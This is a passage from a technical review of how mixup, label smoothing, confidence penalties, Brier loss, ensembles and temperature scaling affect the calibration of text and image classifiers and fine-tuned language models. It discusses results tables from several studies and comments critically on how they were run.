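Ordinary mixup raised ECE in all six comparisons and also lowered accuracy. After at most three passes through the data, these networks were already well calibrated without mixup, so there was little overconfidence to remove. Mixup probably made them underconfident, as it did image networks.

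Another of their tests makes that doubtful. When they ran the SNLI networks on MNLI, a similar task with more varied text, BERT's ECE was 7.1% without mixup and 19.5% with it. If the mixup network was underconfident on both datasets, its average confidence was about 81% on SNLI and 50% on MNLI, a drop of 31 points. If it was overconfident on both, the figures were about 97% and 89%, a drop of 8 points. Ordinary BERT's confidence dropped by about 12 points, if it was overconfident on both, so overconfidence is the more plausible reading for the mixup network too. Mixup may therefore have made BERT more overconfident.

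That could be an effect of the comparison, because Park and Caragea took the results without mixup from an earlier paper by Desai and Durrett instead of rerunning those networks. They copied the training settings, but other differences between the two sets of runs could still matter when the baseline error is only 2%.

Their own method, guided mixup, chooses which texts to mix. It first measures how easy each training example is by taking the gap between the true class's logit and the largest other logit, averaged over training. Examples above the median count as easy and the rest as hard. It then pairs each example with two from the other group, the most similar and the least similar, judging similarity by how the loss responds to each logit. It mixes the paired texts at the CLS vector.

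Guided mixup lowered ECE in five of the six comparisons. The choice of partners may not fully explain this, because the method also puts 80% of the loss weight on the unmixed example and only 10% on each blend, whereas ordinary mixup trains on blends alone. Guided mixup's advantage nearly disappears after temperature scaling, when ECE on the three tasks is 0.9–1.1% for ordinary BERT and 0.8–1.0% for guided mixup.

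### A strong penalty on BERT

Neither of those papers tested the confidence penalty. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) compared it with mixup on BERT in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*. They first showed how overconfident BERT could be. On 15 of the 20 topics in 20 Newsgroups, a small convolutional network had an accuracy of 83.9% and an ECE of 4.0%, while BERT had an accuracy of 87.4% and an ECE of 9.5%.

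Every method was run with five random seeds, and its strength was tuned for the lowest ECE on held-out data. The values tried ranged from 0.05 to 5 for the penalty's β and from 0.1 to 0.4 for mixup's α. The table gives ECE in percent on 20 Newsgroups, scientific articles in 134 categories (WOS), and questions posted to Yahoo in ten categories.

| | 20 Newsgroups | WOS | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 11.61 | 6.74 | 10.54 |
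| Standard training, temperature scaling | 8.17 | 4.43 | 4.24 |
| Label smoothing | 6.15 | 4.67 | 3.61 |
| Confidence penalty | 6.10 | 3.35 | 2.96 |
| Mixup on word embeddings | 9.02 | 4.21 | 5.18 |
| Mixup on last-layer features | 7.78 | 6.68 | 6.07 |
| Kong and colleagues' method | 4.43 | 3.04 | 3.42 |

The penalty did better than either form of mixup on all three datasets. When some of the classes were removed from each dataset, the penalty beat mixup on word embeddings in two cases out of three. Kong and colleagues had warned that the penalty could "needlessly hurt legitimate high confident predictions", but in these results it greatly improved calibration, and its accuracy was slightly higher than that of standard training throughout.

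Training methods rarely beat temperature scaling, as the penalty does here. On 20 Newsgroups, the data split may be part of the reason. The posts in the standard test set are later than those in the training set, and Kong and colleagues fitted the temperature on posts held out from the training set. If the network does better on the held-out posts than on later ones, the fitted temperature will be too low for the test set.

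Their own method applies both ideas more selectively. For each training text, it shifts the embeddings slightly in the direction that brings the text's features closer to those of another text, and gives the result a label with 90% of its weight on the original class and 10% on the other text's class. It also creates a second, more distorted version of the text and rewards high entropy only on that version, so it does not penalize confident predictions on ordinary text. The method had the lowest ECE on every dataset except Yahoo, where the plain penalty was slightly better.

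### The Brier score as a training loss

Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, made the most detailed comparison of the two methods on text. They also trained networks with the Brier score in place of cross-entropy. For one example with the one-hot label y, this loss is:

Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

If the true class has probability p and the other K − 1 classes share the rest equally, the gradient on the true class's logit is

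−2p(1 − p)² · K/(K − 1)

For cross-entropy, the gradient is −(1 − p). The Brier gradient has an extra factor of 1 − p, so it shrinks much sooner as the network becomes confident. The table compares the two gradients for three classes. A negative gradient means that training raises the first logit.

| Output | True class | Cross-entropy gradient on first logit | Brier gradient on first logit |
|---|---|---|---|
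| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | −0.100 | −0.027 |
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 1 | −0.010 | −0.0003 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 2 | +0.980 | +0.058 |

At 90% confidence in the right answer, the Brier loss pushes about a quarter as hard as cross-entropy, and at 99% only 3% as hard. In this respect it resembles focal loss. But unlike both cross-entropy and focal loss, it hardly corrects the network when the network is almost certain of a wrong answer, as the last row shows. That reduces the pressure to memorize mislabeled examples, but it could also lower accuracy on hard examples that the network might have learned.

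Unlike cross-entropy with a confidence penalty, the Brier loss is a proper scoring rule.

### RoBERTa on three datasets

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for ten epochs on TREC (six classes, about 4,900 training texts), SST2 (film review sentences labelled positive or negative, about 7,000) and 20 Newsgroups (about 9,100). They averaged every result over five random seeds and measured ECE with 15 bins. For mixup, they blended the CLS vectors. They chose the strength of each method by its classification performance, whereas Kong's team had chosen it by ECE.

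These are the results with all the training data, as ECE with accuracy in brackets, both in percent:

| | TREC | SST2 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.41 (97.40) | 4.13 (94.35) | 9.51 (86.00) |
| Cross-entropy + confidence penalty | 2.44 (97.24) | 4.05 (94.05) | 9.41 (86.13) |
| Cross-entropy + label smoothing | 2.06 (97.28) | 3.75 (94.21) | 9.81 (86.14) |
| Mixup | 1.55 (97.20) | 3.61 (94.57) | 8.72 (86.21) |
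| Brier loss | 1.80 (97.04) | 2.95 (94.48) | 7.06 (86.06) |
| Brier loss + confidence penalty | 1.35 (97.28) | 3.21 (94.97) | 6.75 (85.77) |
| Brier loss + label smoothing | 1.41 (96.92) | 2.78 (94.34) | 6.76 (86.15) |

With standard training, RoBERTa was about as overconfident on TREC as a model with its accuracy can be. It got 2.6% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 2.41%, so its average confidence must have been close to 100%.

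Mixup reduced ECE on all three datasets, by 36%, 13% and 8%. It also reduced test cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, from 0.152 to 0.116 on TREC and from 0.264 to 0.190 on SST2. The TREC test set has only about 500 questions, and Kim and colleagues give no standard errors, so differences of a few tenths of a point on TREC are weak evidence.

Adding the confidence penalty to cross-entropy changed ECE by at most 0.1 points, as one would expect from its low strength of β = 0.001. In the earlier three-class example, β = 0.1 cancelled about a quarter of the push towards higher confidence, so β = 0.001 would cancel about a quarter of one percent. By the balance-point formula, the gap between logits could grow to about 1,000 before the penalty stopped it, so the penalty does not limit the gap in practice.

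Kim and colleagues tried 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1, and settled on the smallest because high values such as 0.1 gave worse accuracy. Kong's team had no such trouble with values of 0.05 and above. The two studies overlap on BERT and 20 Newsgroups, where they used nearly the same number of training posts and the same number of epochs:

| BERT on 20 Newsgroups | Standard training | Confidence penalty |
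|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, β = 0.001 | 9.98 (85.45) | 10.26 (85.45) |
| Kong and colleagues, β of 0.05 or more | 11.61 (84.55) | 6.10 (84.83) |

The studies may differ in other ways, but the strength of the penalty is the most likely reason for the gap. Kim's result shows that a tiny penalty does almost nothing, but it provides little evidence about how the method performs at a useful strength.

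### How much the Brier loss contributes

Kim and colleagues group the Brier loss, the confidence penalty and label smoothing together as "confidence penalty losses", and conclude that a strong such penalty greatly improves calibration. Most of that improvement comes from the Brier loss. On 20 Newsgroups, the Brier loss alone lowered ECE by 2.45 points, compared with 2.76 when combined with the confidence penalty. On TREC, the Brier loss accounted for a little over half of the reduction. On SST2, it did better alone than with the confidence penalty.

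The penalty has slightly more influence when added to the Brier loss, because the Brier gradient shrinks so quickly that even a penalty with β = 0.001 can eventually match it. Setting the two gradients equal gives a confidence limit between 99.6% and 99.8% for these three datasets, which is still weak. ECE changed only slightly, rising in some cases and falling in others.

When the researchers repeated the experiments with BERT, the Brier loss again lowered ECE on TREC (from 2.4% to 1.3%) and 20 Newsgroups (from 10.0% to 7.3%). On SST2, the Brier loss left ECE unchanged at 5.2%, and mixup raised it to 5.9%. So neither method lowered ECE for every combination of model and dataset in the study.

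### Altering words without softening labels

Kim and colleagues also tested ways of altering the words themselves. The most effective, called EDA, replaces some words with synonyms and randomly deletes, swaps or inserts others, while keeping the label one-hot. With all the training data, models trained with EDA had an ECE of 1.87% on TREC, 2.95% on SST2 and 8.69% on 20 Newsgroups, close to mixup's 1.55%, 3.61% and 8.72%. A gentler method that only inserts punctuation marks had little effect on calibration and slightly worsened it on 20 Newsgroups.

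The new training examples that EDA creates can improve calibration without soft labels, whereas in the 2019 image experiments, blending images without blending their labels lost the calibration benefit. This is probably because the original label usually still fits an altered sentence, but neither original label fits a nearly even blend of two images.

To explain why some augmentations work better, Kim and colleagues measured distances between texts in RoBERTa's last attention layer. Mixup and EDA generally produced examples further from the original training texts and closer to the test texts than the gentler methods. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added variety brings the training data closer to unseen data. They compared only four methods, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

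### Combining everything with an ensemble

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, each trained separately from a different random start. With RoBERTa, every member begins from the same pretrained weights, and only the weights near the output differ at the start. This leaves less room for the members to disagree, and Kim and colleagues found that the members disagreed less when trained on all the data than on 10% of it. Mixup and the combination of Brier loss and penalty each made the members disagree more.

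MIMO trains several subnetworks inside one model, which takes less compute than training a deep ensemble. A version adapted for RoBERTa gives each subnetwork its own first and last attention layers and shares the layers in between. With two subnetworks, training took about 16% longer than for a single RoBERTa, whereas a deep ensemble of two took twice as long as the single model.

The table gives ECE in percent as they added one method after another, with all the training data and with a random 10% of it:

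| | TREC | SST2 | 20 Newsgroups | TREC, 10% | SST2, 10% | 20 Newsgroups, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.41 | 4.13 | 9.51 | 4.08 | 7.42 | 11.37 |
| Deep ensemble alone | 2.09 | 3.10 | 7.90 | 2.89 | 4.88 | 7.51 |
| Brier loss + penalty | 1.35 | 3.21 | 6.75 | 2.48 | 5.68 | 6.62 |
| Brier loss + penalty + mixup | 1.95 | 2.12 | 5.13 | 2.23 | 4.52 | 6.39 |
| The same three + MIMO | 2.04 | 2.12 | 4.69 | 1.96 | 3.13 | 2.94 |
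| The same three + deep ensemble | 2.78 | 1.56 | 3.67 | 3.24 | 2.36 | 2.00 |

On SST2 and 20 Newsgroups, the full combination with a deep ensemble had the lowest ECE. With 10% of the data, it cut ECE on 20 Newsgroups from 11.4% to 2.0%. Accuracy was higher than with standard training in all six columns.

On TREC with all the data, ECE got worse with each addition to the Brier loss and penalty, and the full ensemble had a higher ECE than standard training. The likely cause is underconfidence, which is also a risk for mixup ensembles on images. The RoBERTa ensemble had an accuracy of 97.44%, so overconfidence could account for at most 2.56 of its 2.78 points of ECE. With BERT, the same combination had an ECE of 2.82% and an accuracy of 97.79%, so at least 0.6 points came from underconfidence. The RoBERTa ensemble had a lower cross-entropy than the Brier loss and penalty alone (0.115 versus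 0.121), so its probabilities were more useful overall despite the higher ECE.

One entry in the 10% results may be a copying error. On TREC, the paper reports the same accuracy (94.76%), ECE (2.23%) and cross-entropy (0.2202) for mixup alone as for the Brier loss, penalty and mixup together. Two different methods are very unlikely to match that closely after averaging over five runs. The accuracy and ECE for EDA alone on TREC also match those for EDA with the Brier loss and penalty. The finding that mixup helps on TREC doesn't depend on these entries, because with BERT and 10% of the data it lowered ECE from 4.4% to 2.8%.

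With 10% of the data, mixup alone barely changed ECE on 20 Newsgroups, leaving it at 11.2%, while the Brier loss reduced it to 7.2%. Zhang and Vaidya's striking results with 32 film reviews are therefore not typical of CLS mixing on small datasets. Their largest reductions came from mixing at earlier layers.

Kim and colleagues did not include temperature scaling in the comparison. Fitting its single parameter might have removed much of RoBERTa's overconfidence without changing the model's accuracy, and with far less computation than an ensemble. Their results show which of the methods they compared gives the best-calibrated network without adjustment after training, when tuned for accuracy.

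### Fine-tuned large language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same methods to much larger models that generate text. Such a model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from its vocabulary, so each step is a classification problem with one class per token. To measure calibration, researchers usually give the model a multiple-choice test and compare the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters.

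Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, studied instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on example requests and good responses. Instruction-tuned versions of several open models were clearly more overconfident than the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The researchers then tuned models themselves with and without label smoothing, and smoothing lowered the calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy.

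The benefit was clear in the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters but much smaller in those with 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to the size of a model's internal vectors relative to its vocabulary. A small model with a large vocabulary cannot concentrate its probability on one token as sharply, so it has less overconfidence for smoothing to remove.

They also wrote a memory-saving program for cross-entropy that supports label smoothing, which the usual ones often don't. Such programs help because storing a probability for every token in a large vocabulary takes a lot of memory.

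The large vocabulary would matter even more for the confidence penalty, because the penalty's limit on confidence falls as the number of classes grows. With β = 0.1 and Llama 3's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, the limit would be about 77%. Applying the penalty to every token would therefore require a much smaller β than image researchers use.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds worse calibration after instruction tuning in every language tested, including languages that the tuning data probably did not contain. It too proposes label smoothing as a remedy. But fine-tuning does not always measurably worsen calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions, and the model's ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions went from 9.7% to 9.9%, well within the margin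 of error.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, compared mixup with label smoothing on models of this size. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on three sets of science questions using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. ARC-Challenge has harder questions than ARC-Easy and SciQ, and only 1,119 of them for training. The table shows two versions of ECE, with 20 bins of equal width and with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, averaged over three runs:

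| ECE, equal width / equal numbers | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 17.2 / 17.1 | 6.5 / 6.5 | 6.4 / 6.1 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 15.2 / 15.5 | 3.8 / 5.4 | 3.2 / 5.6 |
| Mixup, α = 0.2 | 10.5 / 10.9 | 6.2 / 6.3 | 5.8 / 5.8 |
| Xie and colleagues' method | 3.6 / 4.2 | 1.7 / 1.8 | 2.2 / 2.6 |

Mixup improved calibration most on ARC-Challenge, where the model was most overconfident, though accuracy there fell from 81.3% to 79.6%. It made little difference on the easier questions.

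Most of label smoothing's apparent gain on SciQ depends on the choice of bins. The calibration error falls from 6.4% to 3.2% by one measure, but only from 6.1% to 5.6% when each bin holds the same number of predictions. With four answers and ε = 0.05, the smoothed label assigns 96% to the right answer, so many predictions probably cluster around that value and land in a single wide bin, where overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out. Llama3.1-8B showed the same discrepancy, with an error of 1.8% by one measure and 4.6% by the other.

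Xie and colleagues' own method also softens the training signal, but by a different amount for each example. They noticed that calibration is often best early in fine-tuning, then worsens while accuracy hardly improves. They therefore save a copy of the model from that early stage, or from before fine-tuning, and add a loss term that keeps the later model's probabilities close to the copy's. The target for each example is close to one-hot if the copy's prediction was confident, and softer if it was not. A second term does something similar with the model's internal features.

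On ARC-Challenge, the first term alone reduced ECE from 17.2% to 7.5%, and both together reduced it to 3.6%. When the researchers took the copy from late in training instead, ECE was 9.7%, which supports the idea that the improvement depends on the early model's uncertainty. The comparison with mixup is less conclusive, because they used a single strength for mixup and label smoothing but chose the strengths of their own terms from a range. They did not test the confidence penalty.

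None of these methods fully corrected miscalibration when the test questions came from a different dataset. After fine-tuning on ARC-Easy, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 25.4% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Label smoothing reduced this to 21.8%, mixup to 23.8%, and the early-model method to 12.5%.

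## Mixup combined with ensembles

Ensembles are usually more accurate than single networks, and Gillis and Trappenberg consider deep ensembles the gold standard for estimating uncertainty. Mixup also makes single networks more accurate and often improves their calibration. But mixup and ensembling both lower confidence, and together they can lower it too far, as probably happened to the RoBERTa ensembles on TREC.

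### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose two networks each assign probabilities to "cat" and "dog". If both give 75% to "cat", their average is also 75%. If one gives 75% to "cat" and the other gives 75% to "dog", their average is 50% for each class.

Wu and Gales (2021) prove in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that, for any number of members and classes, an ensemble's confidence never exceeds the average confidence of its members. This is because no member gives the ensemble's chosen class more probability than it gives its own top class. If each member's average confidence equals its accuracy, the ensemble's average confidence is at most the members' average accuracy, so an ensemble that is more accurate than its members is underconfident.

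An example with two ensemble members and 100 images shows the effect. Each member classifies 75 images correctly. They agree on 80 images, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 20. Each member is therefore right on 10 of those 20, so both are right on 65 of the 80 images where they agree, or 81%.

Suppose an ensemble averages the probabilities of two classifiers that sort 100 images into two classes. Mixup has trained both members to give 75% confidence to every prediction, and each is right on 75 images, so each is perfectly calibrated. They agree on 80 images and disagree on the other 20. The ensemble therefore has 75% confidence on the 80 and 50% on the 20, where it picks a class at random and gets half right. Its average confidence is 70%, but its accuracy is still 75%.

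Now suppose that without mixup the members make the same predictions at 80% confidence:

| | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 80% | 75% | 5% |
| One network, mixup | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Ensemble | 74% | 75% | 1% |
| Ensemble, mixup | 70% | 75% | 5% |

Mixup alone removes the overconfidence, and averaging alone nearly does. Using both replaces 5 points of overconfidence with 5 points of underconfidence.

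For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, work out how much averaging changes confidence. Let p be the probability given to the first class, and let y be 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. Their score is

D(p) = E[(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

It is zero for a calibrated classifier, and for a given Brier score it falls as the predictions become less confident. For an equal average of K members,

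D(ensemble) = average D(members) − (1/K²) Σᵢⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²]

In the mixup example, both members have a score of zero, and their probabilities differ by 0.5 on a fifth of the images. The last term is therefore 0.025, and the ensemble's score is −0.025. Disagreement also lets an ensemble correct its members' mistakes, so the loss of confidence is hard to avoid.

### The experiments on CIFAR

Wen and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with Wide ResNet 28-10, which has 28 layers. They used α = 1, averaged the results over five random seeds, and tried three kinds of ensemble:

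- A deep ensemble of four separately trained networks.
- MC dropout, which trains one network but keeps dropout switched on at prediction time. It averages 20 predictions, each with different parts of the network switched off.
- BatchEnsemble, whose four members share most of their weights. Each member multiplies the shared weight in row a and column b of a layer by rₐ·s_b, where r and s are short lists of numbers that it learns for itself. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an extra member adds about 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

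Mixup raised accuracy but worsened calibration for all three kinds of ensemble on both datasets. The table gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets, both in percent. Class-adjusted mixup is the researchers' proposed fix. The last row comes from a separate test with ResNet-50.

| | No mixup | Mixup | Class-adjusted mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble | 1.8 (96.22) | 6.4 (96.98) | 1.2 (96.94) |
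| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | 0.8 (96.66) | 6.2 (97.11) | 1.9 (96.95) |
| CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble | 2.8 (81.85) | 9.7 (83.12) | 2.3 (83.02) |
| CIFAR-100, deep ensemble | 2.1 (82.70) | 9.4 (83.90) | 5.2 (83.68) |
| ImageNet, BatchEnsemble | 2.0 (77.0) | 2.1 (77.5) | 1.5 (77.4) |

On clean CIFAR images, mixup made the ensembles' ECE three to eight times as large and raised their accuracy by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. On corrupted images, where networks tend to be overconfident, mixup improved the ensembles' calibration.

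Wen and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 predictions into 15 confidence bins and plotted accuracy minus confidence for each, so values above zero mean underconfidence. They compared a single network and a BatchEnsemble, each with and without mixup. Only the two mixup models were above zero, and the ensemble was more underconfident than the single network. Wen and colleagues call this pattern compounding underconfidence, and they also found it with MC dropout and deep ensembles.

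The single mixup network was already underconfident at α = 1, and averaging made the underconfidence worse. In the worked example, mixup had corrected the confidence exactly before averaging lowered it too far. The experiment therefore doesn't show how an ensemble of well-calibrated mixup networks would have performed.

It is also unclear how much averaging contributed to the BatchEnsemble results. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) found that BatchEnsemble behaved much like one network when ResNet-18 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 without mixup. Its ECE was 3.2%, compared with 3.4% for a single network and 0.7% for a deep ensemble. Its members' probabilities also differed less than the deep ensemble's, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence (zero when the probabilities are identical) of 0.002 compared with 0.037.

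If the ensemble members in the mixup experiments were that similar, most of BatchEnsemble's underconfidence came from the strong mixing. Wen's team used larger networks and trained them for 250 epochs instead of 75, so the ensemble members may have differed more. The deep ensembles are better evidence for compounding because their members disagree.

### Soft labels as the cause

Wen and colleagues attribute the problem to mixup's soft labels. They argue that a single network has no other way to learn to be less confident, but an ensemble already expresses uncertainty through disagreement among its members. To test whether the problem was specific to mixup, they trained the three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of label smoothing. ECE got worse for all three, particularly at smoothing strengths of 0.2 and above.

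AugMix blends several altered versions of the same image and keeps the original label. On CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble with AugMix had an ECE of 1.0%, and adding mixup raised it to 1.7%. Both results fit the explanation that soft labels harm an ensemble's calibration. However, for deep ensembles on CIFAR-100, AugMix alone raised ECE from 2.1% to 5.1%, so soft labels are probably not the only way that augmentation can harm calibration in ensembles.

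### Mixing only the overconfident classes

Class-adjusted mixup (CAMixup) fixes this by applying mixup only to classes on which the model is overconfident. After each epoch, it measures accuracy and average confidence for every class on held-out images. If a class's accuracy is higher than its average confidence, CAMixup leaves that class's training images unmixed in the next epoch. Otherwise, it applies ordinary mixup to them.

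Suppose the model recognizes 98% of ships with an average confidence of 96%, and 90% of cats with an average confidence of 94%. The next epoch then applies mixup to the cat images but not the ship images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, mixup was active for cars and ships in less than 10% of epochs, and for cats and dogs in more than 80%.

With BatchEnsemble, the repair kept nearly all of mixup's accuracy and gave a lower ECE than training without mixup. It worked less well for deep ensembles. On CIFAR-100, it reduced their ECE from 9.4% with ordinary mixup to 5.2%, but training without mixup gave 2.1%.

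Wen and colleagues acknowledge this shortfall and suggest that mixup leaves deep ensembles worse calibrated to begin with. Their figures for ordinary mixup don't support that, since deep ensembles had a slightly lower ECE than BatchEnsemble on both datasets. A more likely reason is that each network in a deep ensemble is trained separately. If the rule uses only that network's confidence, it stops mixing a class once the network is no longer overconfident on it, and averaging the networks then makes the ensemble underconfident. BatchEnsemble's members are more alike, so averaging them lowers confidence less.

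The rule also relies on noisy measurements when there are many classes. The researchers held out 2,500 images, or about 25 per class on CIFAR-100, so one extra mistake lowers a class's measured accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

On ImageNet, mixup raised BatchEnsemble's ECE by only 0.1 points, compared with 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.9 on CIFAR-100. Wen and colleagues say that the problem "also occurs on ImageNet", but this increase is weak support for that. Compared with ordinary mixup, their correction lowered ECE by 0.6 points and accuracy by 0.1 points. They did not report ImageNet results for deep ensembles with mixup, so only the two CIFAR datasets support the large increase in ECE.

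### One temperature for the whole ensemble

A simpler repair is to fit one temperature to the ensemble after training. Rahaman and Thiery tested this on ensembles of 30 ResNet-18 networks trained with mixup at α = 1, using only 1,000 images from CIFAR-10:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no mixup | 63.7% | 20.7% | 0.556 |
| One network, mixup | 66.5% | 7.0% | 0.463 |
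| Ensemble, mixup | 70.7% | 13.9% | 0.431 |
| Ensemble, mixup, one temperature | 69.9% | 3.3% | 0.414 |

Averaging the mixup networks doubled ECE, which reached 12.4% with only four networks, but it improved the Brier score, so the ensemble's probabilities were more useful overall even before rescaling. Temperature scaling then removed most of the calibration error. The fitted temperature was below 1 in every experiment, so scaling raised confidence. Fitting it took 50 of the 1,000 images away from training, which probably explains the small loss of accuracy.

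The temperature has to fit the ensemble's averaged predictions, not each member's separately. Rahaman and Thiery showed this with networks trained on all of CIFAR-100 without mixup. Single networks had an accuracy of 70.8% and an ECE of 9.8%, and averaging their predictions gave an accuracy of 78.4% and an ECE of 5.9%. When each network got its own temperature before averaging, the ECE of single networks fell to 2.1%, but that of their ensemble rose to 13.2%. Fitting one temperature to the ensemble gave it an ECE of 3.4%.

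Most of the 13.2% comes from higher accuracy. If the ensemble was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 65%. Its members were calibrated, so their average confidence must have been close to their accuracy of 71%. Averaging therefore lowered confidence by roughly 6 points and raised accuracy by almost 8.

Applying the temperature before or after averaging makes little difference, as long as it is fitted to the ensemble's output. Rahaman and Thiery found this, and so did *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020). In Wu and Gales's experiments on CIFAR-100, a Wide ResNet ensemble had an ECE of 3.2% without rescaling, 1.9% with temperatures applied to the members before averaging, and 1.8% with one temperature applied afterwards.

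Temperature scaling does not always improve an ensemble's calibration. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) found that adding a temperature to an ensemble gave inconsistent results, while ensemble averaging helped much more consistently. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested ensembles of four or eight networks on images, graphs, tables and news articles. A single shared temperature improved ECE on three of the four tasks, often modestly, but could worsen it on the graphs. On images, giving each network its own temperature improved the individual networks' ECE but worsened the ensemble's.

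Neither of those two studies used mixup. An ensemble without mixup may need hardly any correction, but the mixup ensembles on CIFAR were off by 6 to 10 points in a consistent direction, and a single temperature can correct that kind of error. The objection to Wen's more elaborate fix is therefore strong, although the direct evidence comes mainly from small training sets. Wen and colleagues reply that temperature scaling does not resolve the conflict between soft labels and ensembles. They also found that adding temperature scaling to class-adjusted mixup further lowered ECE on clean images, so the two methods can work together.

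### A weaker mixup for ensembles

A smaller α might avoid much of the problem. In the 2019 study, α = 1 made even a single network underconfident, so Wen's choice of that value may account for a large part of the harm. But an α that calibrates a single network would be too large for an ensemble, because the members need to stay overconfident by about as much as averaging will correct.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt found something similar for weight decay. When they chose its strength by the ensemble's held-out loss instead of a single network's, the best value was lower on three of the four tasks. For the image ensemble on CIFAR-10, the weaker setting reduced ECE from 0.9% to 0.6% and left the error rate almost unchanged. On the tabular data, it improved accuracy but raised ECE from 0.1% to 0.4%.

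They also compared two stopping rules. One stopped each network when its own held-out loss stopped improving, and the other stopped all of them when the ensemble's loss did. The second rule trained the networks for longer, which generally made them worse calibrated individually but gave a more accurate ensemble. It also improved the ensemble's ECE on three tasks and left it about the same on the fourth. Applying temperature scaling afterwards gave no significant further benefit.

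By the same reasoning, α should be chosen based on the ensemble's performance. That would require training a full ensemble for each value tried, whereas a temperature can be fitted to an existing ensemble.

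## Temperature scaling after mixup

Most of the comparisons so far evaluate networks as they come out of training, but anyone with a few thousand spare labelled images can also fit a temperature. A fairer test compares mixup and standard networks, each at its own best temperature. Mixup networks often have lower ECE than standard networks before scaling and usually have higher ECE afterwards, though mostly by small margins.

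### Conflicting early reports

A year after the 2019 study found that mixup improved calibration, Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes reported in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* that it often worsened it. They trained several ResNets, Wide ResNets and DenseNets (in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers) and averaged the results. The table gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets, both in percent. Birds and Cars are collections of larger photographs with about 200 classes each.

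| | Standard training | Mixup | Mixup with an added calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 11.6 (77.2) | 3.7 (80.0) | 2.4 (79.8) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 (94.8) | 4.4 (96.0) | 1.6 (95.9) |
| Birds | 2.4 (78.5) | 14.2 (79.6) | 5.0 (79.7) |
| Cars | 2.1 (86.7) | 18.1 (86.7) | 2.8 (89.6) |
| SVHN | 1.9 (96.3) | 5.0 (96.4) | 2.2 (96.0) |

Mixup helped only on CIFAR-100, where the standard networks were worst calibrated. On Cars, the mixup networks misclassified 13.3% of the images, so overconfidence can explain at most 13.3 of the 18.1 points of ECE, and at least 4.8 points came from underconfidence.

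Maroñas and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2019 study to their deeper networks. But they also say that deeper networks are worse calibrated to begin with, and if that means more overconfidence, mixup should have had more to correct. Stronger mixing is a likelier cause. They took their settings from the original mixup paper, which used α = 1 on CIFAR, whereas the 2019 study's main experiments stopped at α = 0.5.

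The last column of the table shows their remedy, which trains for accuracy and calibration jointly. An extra loss term penalizes the squared difference between average confidence and accuracy on each minibatch. Combined with mixup, it lowered ECE on all five datasets. Without mixup, it had almost no effect. A standard network soon classifies nearly every training image correctly, so the extra term pushes confidence towards 100%, just as cross-entropy does.

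None of these figures include temperature scaling.

### Why some networks are harder to rescale

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, tested how temperature scaling affects networks already trained with a calibration remedy. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups. They compared label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the size of the logits against standard training, with five runs each. The table shows ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling.

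| | Standard training | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.0 → 0.7 | 1.8 → 1.4 | 1.9 → 1.2 | 1.0 → 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4 → 1.0 | 2.7 → 2.5 | 2.9 → 2.7 | 3.0 → 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.5 → 1.4 | 2.3 → 1.4 | 8.1 → 3.9 | 2.3 → 2.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.8 → 3.1 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 13.3 → 2.7 | 3.8 → 3.8 |

Before temperature scaling, standard training had the worst calibration in every row. After scaling, it had the lowest ECE in 11 of the 12 comparisons, although on CIFAR-100 its ECE was only 0.02 points lower than label smoothing's. It had the lowest ECE in all 12 when temperature scaling was replaced by histogram binning, which sets a prediction's confidence to the held-out accuracy of its bin.

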